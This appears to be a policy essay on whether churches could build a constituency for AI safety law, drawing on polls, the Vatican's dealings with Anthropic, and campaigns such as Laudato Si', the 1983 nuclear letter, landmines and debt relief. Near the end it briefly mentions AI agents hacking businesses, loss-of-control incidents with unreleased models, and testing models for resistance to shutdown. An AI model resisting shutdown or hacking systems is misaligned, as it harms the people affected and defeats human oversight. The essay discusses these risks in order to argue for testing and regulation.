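Asked whether Anthropic's reputation as a human-centred company had influenced the Vatican's decision to engage with it, Cardinal Michael Czerny replied, "I'm sure it did", according to CBS News' *Pope Leo calls for "disarming" of AI in technology-focused encyclical* (2026). Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had probably improved that reputation, and the Vatican's invitation improved it further. Yet its models were still in military and intelligence use at the time, as CBS News reporters had seen.

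Czerny denied that the invitation was an endorsement: "We dialogue with anyone," he said. "We don't endorse." But the Church cannot control what others conclude from the event. Five days later, Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone*, suggested that governments should ask what "Silicon Valley and the Holy See" know that they do not. Wagman treated one founder of one company as representing Silicon Valley, and the founder's agreement with the pope as a reason to listen to both.

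Anthropic has good arguments on its side. Olah warned listeners in his speech not to rely on the good intentions of AI companies, which he would be unlikely to do if he were seeking an endorsement. Anthropic also kept its two limits when doing so threatened billions of dollars in revenue, and a company that only wanted to look ethical could have found a cheaper way. Brian Boyd, who co-wrote the scholars' brief, told Crux that people should defend even "an imperfect corporation" when the government threatens it for standing up for basic principles.

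The invitation also helped the Church by bringing its encyclical to people in the technology industry who would not normally read one, and Church officials can learn from engineers how the systems work. Public ties with the Church can also make a company easier to criticise. If Anthropic dropped its limit on autonomous weapons, journalists would remind it of Olah's request for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing".

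The charge is stronger when the same person advises a company and then defends it. Green reviewed Claude's constitution and later helped write a brief that described Anthropic's method of training models on written principles. The brief's short biography of him mentions his teaching and research but not the review. The scholars declared that only they and their lawyers had paid for the brief, and Green has openly pointed out where the Church and Anthropic disagree. There is therefore no sign that the company bought his support, but a judge or reader would still want to know about both roles.

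Religious advisers could protect themselves by publishing what they told a company and which of their suggestions it rejected. They could also agree in advance on what would make them withdraw. For the fourteen scholars, an obvious case would be Anthropic deciding that Claude had become reliable enough to choose whom to kill.

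## Whether religious communities could press for AI safety

The Catholic scholars who backed Anthropic and the nuns who challenged Amazon made serious arguments, but they were small groups. Politicians and executives respond more reliably to a constituency, a group organised enough to reward or punish them over an issue. A senator can ignore a theologian's letter more easily than 4,000 churchgoers in her state who intend to remember how she voted on testing AI models.

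To press for AI safety, religious communities would need members who care, leaders who agree, an organisation that can mobilise people, and a demand officials have the power to meet. Member support is currently the weakest of these. Many members worry about AI, but hardly any Americans base their vote on it.

### What members think about AI

Pollsters have often asked religious Americans how they feel about AI, but seldom what they want the government to do. Two Christian research firms surveyed people in autumn 2025 and published the results in Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Barna Group's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* (2026). The Institute for Family Studies, a family-policy group that wants AI regulated, reports a larger survey in *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*. Two national surveys followed the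 encyclical. YouGov (2026) began interviewing four days after its publication, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) covers late June.

| Survey | People questioned | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeway Research, Sept 2025 | 1,200 Protestant churchgoers | "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity" | 61% agreed |
| Barna Group, Nov 2025 | 1,514 adults | Whether they trust AI to help them grow spiritually | 48% of practising Christians did |
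| Institute for Family Studies, reported Jan 2026 | Almost 6,200 Americans, mostly in six states | How AI will affect society | 71% negative, 29% intrigued or excited |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | Adults nationwide | AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean | 83% agreed |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Whether AI makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% more concerned |

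A Baptist could agree with the Lifeway statement because chatbots misquote the Bible, without wanting Congress to act. Agreement was higher among people with evangelical beliefs (67%) than among other churchgoers (55%). Lifeway also phoned 1,003 Protestant pastors that month, according to Christianity Daily. They worried mostly about honesty and trust in ministry. Christianity Today (2026) reports that 76% of the pastors thought AI's programming might be biased, and 62% worried that people who used AI were not admitting it.

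Barna's figure shows that many Christians who worry about AI also rely on it. A Barna researcher told Christianity Daily that the data were "genuinely confounding", because large majorities also feared that AI would misinterpret scripture or undermine spiritual leaders. People who use AI regularly may still want the government to test it, as drivers want crash tests, but they are unlikely to join a campaign to stop it.

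The YouGov poll is the best evidence about the encyclical. The pollsters presented statements without saying who had made them, and people who like the pope agreed with his statements at much the same rate as people who don't. This suggests his ideas on AI are less divisive than he is. But Leo's statements were easy to accept, since agreeing with them didn't mean supporting a law. One was the statement about love and work. The other, which 61% agreed with, was that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering as long as they keep their capacity for relationship and love.

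Only 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anybody builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, everyone on Earth will die. Half disagreed. Yet *Voters concerned about AI advancement, data center construction, polls show* (Scanlon, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September in which a majority saw "a real risk the technology could destroy humanity". Events over the summer may explain part of the difference, but the wording probably explains more, since it is much easier to agree that something could happen than that it will.

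The Institute for Family Studies found that voters agreed more with Leo's statement that AI must be designed for the human good than with the investor Marc Andreessen's that it may be one of the best things people have ever made. This is weak evidence of support for regulation, because even Andreessen would presumably accept Leo's statement. The 71% in the table should also be read cautiously, because the two answers add up to 100%, which suggests that people with mixed feelings had no middle option. Pew's usual question lets them say they are equally concerned and excited.

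It is not clear that religious people now worry more about AI than others do. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Latest Marquette Poll Finds Deep Skepticism of Data Centers and AI* (2026) found doubts in every demographic group. Older polls found a difference. Evangelicals were among those most worried about AI's threat to humanity in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Business Insider reported in 2023. Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence* (2024) reported a January 2024 survey of 2,506 adults that found practising Christians more sceptical than the general public.

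Nearly all of this evidence concerns American Christians. A nationally representative U.S. sample of 1,500 people contains perhaps 15 Muslims, too few to report separately. Most of the world's 1.4 billion Catholics live outside the United States.

AI also competes with other issues for voters' attention. In a New York Times/Siena poll that Scanlon reports, less than 1% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote. In a congressional district where 300,000 people vote, that would be fewer than 3,000 people. They could decide a close race, but only if they all wanted the same thing and the candidates knew it. The figure may have risen since the interviews, because AI executives issued new warnings before the poll was published.

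### Leaders who have joined safety appeals

Some religious leaders have gone further than their members. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the Franciscan Paolo Benanti, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who served under Presidents Obama and Biden. The evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez had sent Trump their own warning that May.

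A year later the institute partnered with the Pontifical Academy for Life on the October 2026 meeting at the Vatican. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said there that the Vatican could help steer AI onto a better path, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said developers admit that if they succeed in building superhuman machines, "there's a good chance that every human being will die". In his address to the participants, Leo did not adopt the institute's call for a ban. The Church has given the institute a respected platform, but the two do not yet have a common demand.

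Other Christians took up the subject in September 2026. Christian (2026), in *Experts*, quotes two Catholic specialists who thought AI leaders' calls for a slowdown were worth heeding. Russell Moore, who once led the Southern Baptists' ethics commission, asks more bluntly in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026) why nobody cares that the heads of the largest AI companies describe their systems as almost beyond human control. CBN News, an American evangelical broadcaster, reported the warnings in *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (2026). In Britain, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* told readers that Christians were "beginning to weigh in" on whether AI could end humanity. These writers, experts and broadcasters can interest churchgoers in the danger but cannot commit a denomination to a campaign.

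Clergy have signed statements in larger numbers when the subject is personhood. In December 2026, more than 200 clergy, theologians and interfaith leaders opposed giving AI legal personhood, according to WORLD's *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026). Legislators could easily grant that request by leaving the law as it is, which would not require anyone to test a model.

### An organisation and a demand

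Churches already have the institutions, meeting places and members that a new campaign takes years to build. Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, counts more than 1,400 universities and 230,000 schools and other educational institutions in the Catholic network. Kim Daniels of Georgetown University, moderating the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI* (2026), pointed to the Church's physical presence in communities around the world. A single parish has a hall, a mailing list and a few hundred people who meet every week.

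Much of the new money has gone into research. The Lilly Endowment, an American foundation, gave the University of Notre Dame $50 million to develop faith-based ethical frameworks for AI, according to The Star. Such frameworks could inform a campaign, but someone would still have to ask parishioners to call their senators, and the US bishops' task force on AI is better placed to do that.

Some churchgoers would not welcome the request. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,592 adults in April and found that most wanted churches to stay out of day-to-day politics. But 42% of the churchgoers in Lifeway's survey said they would value a sermon on AI. A pastor might do better to begin with an evening for parents about chatbots and bring up legislation once people have concerns that only a law can address.

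A campaign also needs a request that an official can carry out. No senator can vote to "disarm" AI in Leo's broad sense, and no single country can guarantee that nobody builds a superintelligence. Twenty organisations made a more usable request to the US Senate on 16 September 2026, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory, independent audits of advanced models, and a federal law that leaves states free to add stricter rules. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, but no church or denomination.

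A church could support all three requests without changing its teaching. It might hesitate over the letter's description of the risks as "plausibly existential", which goes beyond what many members believe. In that case, it could send a separate letter making the same requests for its own reasons.

### Catholics and *Laudato Si'*

The closest precedent is *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, which also asked governments to restrain powerful industries. Researchers at George Mason and Yale universities surveyed a national sample that spring and the same people again in the autumn (*The Francis Effect*, 2015). The share of Catholics who thought global warming was happening rose by 10 percentage points, and 35% of Catholics said the pope's position had influenced their own. But the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard the pope's message, the Paris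 climate talks were approaching, and people are poor judges of what changed their minds.

Nan Li and colleagues found much less in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016). They questioned 2,755 adults, more than 700 of them Catholic, some shortly before the encyclical came out and others shortly after. They found no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned. Conservative Catholics, whose church and political allies disagreed, gave the pope less credibility on the subject.

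People with strong views may have been more likely to notice the encyclical, which would partly explain the pattern. The interviews were also too early to detect a slow effect through schools and parishes.

Many parishes probably heard little about climate change from their bishops. Sabrina Danielsen, Daniel DiLeo and Emily Burke, in *U.S. Catholic bishops' silence and denialism on climate change* (2021), found that only 93 of the 12,077 columns bishops wrote for diocesan publications between June 2014 and June 2019 mentioned it. The researchers did not count homilies or school programmes, through which bishops can also speak. But a bishop who considered the subject urgent would probably have written about it at least once in five years.

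Religious communities start from a better position on AI than they did on climate change, which had divided the American parties long before 2015. In the YouGov poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. The American bishops have also been quicker to act. Their president welcomed the new encyclical "with gratitude and praise" in USCCB's *Archbishop Coakley Welcomes Pope Leo XIV’s Encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, and they were lobbying Congress within four months.

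Leo mostly needs people who already agree with him to care more, whereas Francis had to persuade people who doubted that climate change existed. The studies of *Laudato Si'* did not measure whether an encyclical can lead people to base their vote on an issue.

### The bishops' letter of 1983

A less authoritative document may have moved more people. In May 1983 the US bishops voted 238 to 9 for *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter on nuclear weapons. As Love explains, such letters rank far below encyclicals, and this one accepted nuclear deterrence only on strict conditions, as a step toward deeper disarmament.

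Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, looked for its effect in *American Catholics Since the Council* (1985). He used the General Social Survey, which asked roughly 1,500 adults whether the government was spending too much on arms. In early 1983, before the vote, 32% of Catholics and the same share of Protestants said it was. A year later, the figure was still 32% among Protestants but had risen to 54% among Catholics.

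Comparing Catholics with Protestants makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because the Protestants had lived through the same year, including a television film about nuclear war that roughly 100 million Americans watched. Still, the survey reached only a few hundred Catholics each time, Greeley relied on one question, and two surveys cannot show how long a change lasted. The letter also did not stop the weapons. Later in May 1983, both houses of Congress voted to release money for testing the MX, a new nuclear missile.

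The bishops had worked on the letter for more than two years, holding hearings and publishing drafts that newspapers and parishes debated. By the time they voted, many Catholics had heard the arguments. Ordinary Catholics had no draft of *Magnifica Humanitas* to discuss. The US bishops could repeat the earlier method by publishing a draft letter on AI and inviting engineers, teachers, soldiers and parents to criticise it.

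### Landmines and debt

The campaign against anti-personnel landmines changed international law. Six organisations, none of them a church, launched it in 1992, and 122 governments signed a ban in 1997. Many churches and religious aid agencies joined the campaign after its launch. Tun Channareth, who had lost both legs to a mine and worked with the Jesuit Refugee Service in Cambodia, helped accept its Nobel Peace Prize in 1997. Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) traces how a network of civil society groups persuaded governments that mines were unacceptable, but his case study cannot separate the churches' contribution from that of doctors and war veterans.

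Landmines were cheap weapons that many armies could give up without losing much, and survivors could meet legislators. Governments and companies expect advanced AI to bring them wealth and military power, and a disaster that has not happened has no victims who can meet legislators. Chatbots' harm to children is more comparable to the landmine case because parents of harmed children have already testified to Congress.

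The campaign for debt relief better shows how a congregation can influence one politician. Jubilee 2000, named after the biblical year of release, asked rich governments to cancel the unpayable debts of the poorest countries. In 1998, about 70,000 people formed a human chain around a summit of world leaders in Birmingham, England. Members of a Presbyterian church in Birmingham, Alabama, lobbied their congressman, Spencer Bachus, a conservative Republican who chaired a House subcommittee that dealt with debt relief. He became one of its main supporters in Congress.

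Joshua Busby compares the American and Japanese decisions on debt relief in *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry* (2007). He argues that campaigners succeeded when they reached the few officials who could block the policy and appealed to values those officials already held. Senator Jesse Helms, a conservative Baptist who had long opposed foreign aid, changed his mind after the singer Bono made the case to him from the Bible.

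Two countries are too few to show how often this works, and the cost was small. Congress approved $435 million in 2000, and no large American industry stood to lose from it. AI companies would have far more reason and money to fight a testing law. Still, a churchgoer in Alabama could copy the method. She could ask her congressman whether he will vote for independent audits of AI models, bring twenty people from her church, and go back after the vote.

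### The pope and the president

In the poll taken after the encyclical, Leo had the highest net rating of the public figures tested, at plus 37, while Trump was at minus 17 (Scanlon, 2026, *Poll*). But Leo has been becoming less popular among Republicans. In April he condemned war and blamed leaders with a "delusion of omnipotence", and Trump called him "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy".

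Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) draws on interviews with 1,848 Catholics in the week after the encyclical. Among Catholics who are Republican or lean Republican, 22% viewed Leo unfavourably, up from 6% in August 2025, and 39% thought he had been too critical of the administration. Still, 72% of this group viewed him favourably, as did 85% of Catholics who attend Mass at least weekly, whom a parish can most easily reach.

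The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that some of the encyclical's passages on power "easily could be interpreted as criticism of the White House". Republican Catholics could therefore hear a request for AI audits as another attack on the president and discount it, as conservative Catholics discounted what Pope Francis said about climate change.

Republican legislators have their own reason for caution. In a June poll reported by Scanlon, 71% of Republicans said they would vote for a primary candidate Trump endorsed, and 20% for an incumbent he opposed. Trump is also more popular with regular worshippers. In an April Marquette Law School poll, 51% of people who attended services once a week approved of his performance, against 26% of those who never went. Many of the people churches can mobilise would therefore have to disagree with a president they support.

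The division is not complete. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, said the encyclical "sounds very profound" (Beecher Local, *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed*, 2026). Conservatives have also used their own publications to argue for restraining AI. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) calls the need for a political response to AI increasingly urgent. *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate* (2026), in the Christian conservative outlet The Washington Stand, reports Republican support for regulating AI companies and making them liable for harm.

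People agree with Pope Leo's ideas about AI whether or not they like him, so advocates don't always need to invoke him. A Baptist group in Tennessee could ask for independent audits without mentioning the encyclical, and would probably have more success that way.

Catholics also disagree with leaders they like. The US bishops strongly oppose mass deportation, but Catholic News Agency (2025) reported that a majority of 1,000 Catholic voters polled in November 2025 supported deporting illegal immigrants on a broad scale. Leaders and members agree more on AI now, but that could change if members came to believe that regulation would put them out of work or help China.

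### War and doctrine

Wartime loyalty is a greater obstacle to limits on military AI than to audits of civilian models. In PRRI's *Competing Visions of America at 250* (2026), 66% of Americans viewed Trump's handling of the war with Iran unfavourably, but 59% of white evangelical Protestants viewed it favourably. In PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics*, 67% of Catholics viewed Trump's handling of the war unfavourably, close to the national share, and 69% wanted the United States to be known as a neighbour that uses force only as a last resort.

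Even so, people who favor peace in general may not support a specific request. If a bishop called for a halt to AI in targeting while his parishioners had sons and daughters at the front, some of them would think he was putting their children in danger. He could answer that he wanted officers to check targets properly, which also protects soldiers from friendly fire, but he would have to make that case to each family.

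The problem is worse for national churches. Love notes that the Russian Orthodox Church blesses the bombs used for nuclear deterrence, which the Catholic Church refuses to do. The Russian church is also one of the largest members of the World Council of Churches, so a council campaign against autonomous weapons could lack support in Russia, one of the countries that resist binding rules.

Christians also disagree about what their faith implies for AI. Peter Thiel, co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave lectures near the Vatican. According to Love, he claimed in them that people who propose AI regulation are the Antichrist. Few Christians are likely to go that far. More commonly, believers who share the Southern Baptists' trust in God's sovereignty over technology may see less need to act quickly.

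Evangelicals do not accept the pope's authority, and Muslim jurists have left open whether an AI could have legal personality. An interfaith campaign based on a shared account of the human person would therefore face many disagreements. A campaign for independent testing would need much less agreement, since Catholics, Baptists and Muslims can all want to know whether a model is dangerous before a company releases it.

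### Children, work and catastrophe

Churchgoers may want different things from AI policy than people who fear a catastrophe. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards by a 9-to-1 Margin* describes a poll of 2,000 adults in which 93% of Harris voters and 96% of Trump voters opposed sexualised chatbots for minors. No question about extinction drew nearly as much agreement. The institute's larger survey found that 51% of workers were at least a little worried about AI replacing them by 2028, and that only 8% of voters thought chatbots could be good friends for children. In a 2025 Pew survey of about 5,000 Americans, 73% wanted AI to play no part in advising people about their faith, according to Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025).

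Lobbyists have noticed these priorities. *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) reports that Catholic policy experts said the encyclical could help lead to rules on children's online safety and worker protection. Congress could pass a narrow bill on chatbots for children, and its leaders could then tell the churches that Congress had dealt with AI.

People who worry about catastrophe can reply that the same laws serve both purposes. If a law requires an outside laboratory to test a model before release, a parent may want the laboratory to check whether the model will flirt with a thirteen-year-old, and a security expert may want it to check whether the model can break into a hospital's computers. Both tests need a laboratory with access to the model, a law that makes the company provide that access, and an official who can delay the release. Once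 these are in place for one test, adding the other is much easier.

Liability can work in a similar way. A company that must pay when its chatbot encourages a child to harm himself has reason to test more carefully, and a broadly worded law would also make it pay when one of its AI agents hacks a business. The Institute for Family Studies found strong support for such liability nationally and in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. In three earlier polls, it also found bipartisan opposition to stopping states from regulating AI (Institute for Family Studies, 2026). The institute signed the September letter to the Senate alongside organisations worried about extinction, which shows that a family-policy group and such organisations can already agree on a text. The letter also treats further safety rules for children's chatbots as worth Congress's attention.

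The overlap has limits. A law that only bans companion chatbots for minors would not affect a powerful model that a company uses internally, and ARI points out that some loss-of-control incidents have involved unreleased models. Damages also deter a company only up to what it can pay. A firm worth $50 billion has no more to lose from a disaster costing $5 trillion than from one costing $50 billion, and after the worst disaster no one would be alive to sue. A safety test also does little for a bookkeeper whose employer replaces her with a model that works perfectly. She would need employment law to provide protections such as notice, severance pay or retraining.

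Much therefore depends on how legislators write the first bill. A church lobbying to protect children could ask for a general requirement that companies submit advanced models to independent testing, including models they use only internally. The tests could first cover sexual exploitation of minors and encouragement of suicide, and the bill could let the regulator add hacking, help with weapons and resistance to shutdown. Parents would get the protection they asked for, and the regulator could test for the other dangers without a new law.
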